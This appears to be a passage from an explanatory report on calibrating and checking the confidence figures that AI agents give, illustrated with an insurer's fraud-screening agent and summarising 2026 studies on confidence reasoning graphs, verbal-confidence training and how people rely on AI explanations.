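| Large claims on new policies | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
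| The same, with a police report | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| All large claims with a police report | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |

The choice between the three groups matters here because they lead to different actions. With the earlier threshold of 80%, the insurer would block the payment if it used the first group and make it if it used either of the others, so the handler should send the claim to an investigator. Over many claims, the insurer can use each grouping to predict outcomes it already knows and keep the one with the lowest Brier score.

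### Calibration: checking the figure against outcomes

Suppose the insurer's log contains 200 fraud flags with a stated confidence of 80% to 90%, and investigators confirm 124 of them. The agent was right 62% of the time, with a 95% interval of 55% to 68%, so bad luck doesn't plausibly explain the gap. The document-search agents had a similar gap, with 61 right answers out of 95 in the same confidence range.

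The insurer can *recalibrate* the agent by reading any figure in this band as 62%. If the agent had stated 85% every time, this would lower the Brier score on these flags from 0.289 to 0.236. The insurer would also stop blocking these payments, because 62% is below its threshold for blocking. If blocking an honest customer costs four units and paying a fraud costs one, blocking all 200 payments costs 76 × 4 = 304 units, while making them all costs 124.

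Recalibration does not show which 76 flags were wrong, because the handler now sees 62% on every flag in the band. Suppose that 120 of the flagged claims had no police report and 108 of those were frauds, while 80 had a report and 16 of those were frauds. The fraud rate is then 90% in the first group and 20% in the second, so 62% is wrong for both. If the insurer blocks only the claims without a report, it blocks 12 honest claims and misses 16 frauds, and its cost falls to 12 × 4 + 16 = 64 units. Adjusting the agent's single figure could not have produced this improvement, which depends on the information about police reports.

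In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real agents. They asked a Qwen model to estimate the probability that agents had completed office tasks, then corrected its estimates with *temperature scaling*, which pulls overconfident figures towards 50% without changing their order. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.49 to 0.16, but the AUROC stayed at 0.60. On software repairs, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers had fitted the correction to office tasks and artificial software bugs, so it may not have suited real repairs.

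An insurer therefore needs outcomes from its own claims. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task and deployment. The insurer should investigate a random sample of flags, because checking only the most suspicious ones would make the agent look more accurate than it is. It should also test the correction on claims newer than those used to fit it, and repeat the test whenever the model or its tools change.

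### Faithfulness: changing the reason

A log shows that the agent saw the count before it flagged the claim, but not that the count caused the flag. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of execution records that showing that a decision depended on something usually requires replaying the run with a change or tracking how information flows through it. The insurer can rerun the agent with a lower count, as in the earlier example of 17 and 6 frauds, and change its other stated reasons one at a time.

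The insurer should repeat this on a sample of claims, because the agent may rely on the count for some and on the address for others. If the agent bases its figure on a statistical analysis, the insurer can also rerun the agent on shuffled data. If the model is open, the insurer can probe its internals for a second estimate of whether the answer is right.

### A confidence figure with its reasons attached

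Most agents give one figure for a whole task, so a reader cannot see which part of the work is doubtful. A *confidence reasoning graph*, the method that King and colleagues propose, breaks the figure into parts in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims. Each must be necessary for success, and together they must be sufficient.
2. The model attaches evidence from the transcript to each of the smallest claims. It labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified, and cites the relevant steps.
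3. A model estimates the probability that each of these claims is true, in a separate call for each one.
4. Software multiplies the probabilities to get a confidence for the whole task.

The table applies the method to the fraud agent, with invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The search found the most relevant past claims | unverified: the agent never checked for police reports | 0.70 |
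| The agent read all twenty files | supporting: the tool results contain all twenty | 0.98 |
| It counted the frauds correctly | supporting: its code returned 17 | 0.97 |
| It followed the insurer's rules for flagging claims | supporting: it cited the right rule | 0.95 |
| Whole task | | 0.63 |

The 63% is the chance that the agent did the screening properly, which is different from the chance that the customer committed fraud. The handler can see that the choice of past claims is the main weakness and check that first.

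King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 completed runs by three agent models. Two other models estimated whether each run had succeeded, first by answering a direct question and then with a graph.

| Tasks | Estimating model | ECE, direct | ECE, graph | AUROC, direct | AUROC, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Software repairs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
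| Office tasks | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Long tasks with written guidance | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Long tasks with written guidance | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The graphs improved calibration in every case. They clearly improved discrimination for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for Qwen, whose AUROC on software repairs fell from 0.66 to 0.57. An estimate with Qwen cost $0.04 to $0.07.

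Much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from multiplying the probabilities, which lowers figures that are usually too high. On a separate set of office tasks, multiplying them gave an ECE of 0.13, while averaging them gave 0.51. Averaging ranked the runs slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.67. Multiplying can also lower the figures too far. On the main set of office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs gave an average confidence of 15%, but the agents completed 39% of the tasks. Still, the method does more than lower the average, because after temperature scaling, the ECE on office tasks was 0.07 for Qwen's graphs and 0.16 for its direct estimates.

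The arithmetic in the last step is exact, but a model estimates the figures that go into it, chooses the claims and labels the evidence. King and colleagues had three language models check the graphs, and found that Qwen often changed a general claim's meaning when rewording it for a specific task. Only 14% to 59% of the rewordings passed, depending on the tasks and the checker. GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs were more logical than Qwen's by these checks but less well calibrated, so good calibration does not show that a graph's reasoning is sound.

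In one of the paper's examples, an agent tried to create a support case with a status that the system did not allow. After the system rejected it, the agent corrected the status and finished the task. The graph included the rejection but not the correction, so the model gave a probability of 0.10 to the claim that the agent had followed the rules, and the overall confidence fell to 0.08. A reader who opened the cited step could find the correction and overrule the figure.

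### Training a model to report its own consistency

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state how often its own sampled answers agree. The researcher, Jon-Paul Cacioli, preregistered the study, filing his plan and criteria for success in advance.

Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Counting correct answers differs from measuring how often the answers agree, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. It also requires an answer key, so an insurer copying the method would need claims that have already been investigated.

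The planned version failed. Cacioli had kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to state 95% almost every time. On new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the condition he had set in advance for stopping.

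Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on randomly shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501. But the model now nearly always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. A user could recalibrate both figures but would still have answers sorted into only two groups. Accuracy remained low, at 49.7%. On multiple-choice questions from a different test, the AUROC reached only 0.616. Because this success came from one unplanned run on one small model, it needs replication.

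### What people do with the figures

Even an accurate figure helps only if people use it well. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students ten visual puzzles with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. The 20 students who also saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors (30 of 80), while the 20 who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% (13 of 80). The differences among the four kinds of AI support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

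The experiment also cannot show that the probabilities themselves made the difference. They came from a specialised puzzle-solving network and the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each group. Nobody had calibrated the probabilities.

The order reversed on questions from a law school admission test, where students corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when given explanations and 35.0% when given probabilities. Differences among the groups were significant. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations and estimated the probabilities itself, often giving very high ones to wrong answers. The prompt also asked it to comment on every answer option, which may have helped students see why another option was better.

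Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

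Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what makes people accept wrong answers. They showed five groups of 25 school leavers difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
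| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports this only in part, because people who saw a reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, 7 points below the answer-only group, but this difference could easily be due to chance because each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

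People also misjudged which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for this 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning traces, although a different model had written the arguments afterwards.

A high figure can also make people more sure of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence.

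An insurer could instead let software decide when to use the agent's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers in the puzzle experiment would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities differed by more than 10 percentage points, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same students decided for themselves. They set the 10-point rule before looking at the students' results but have not tested it on a new group.
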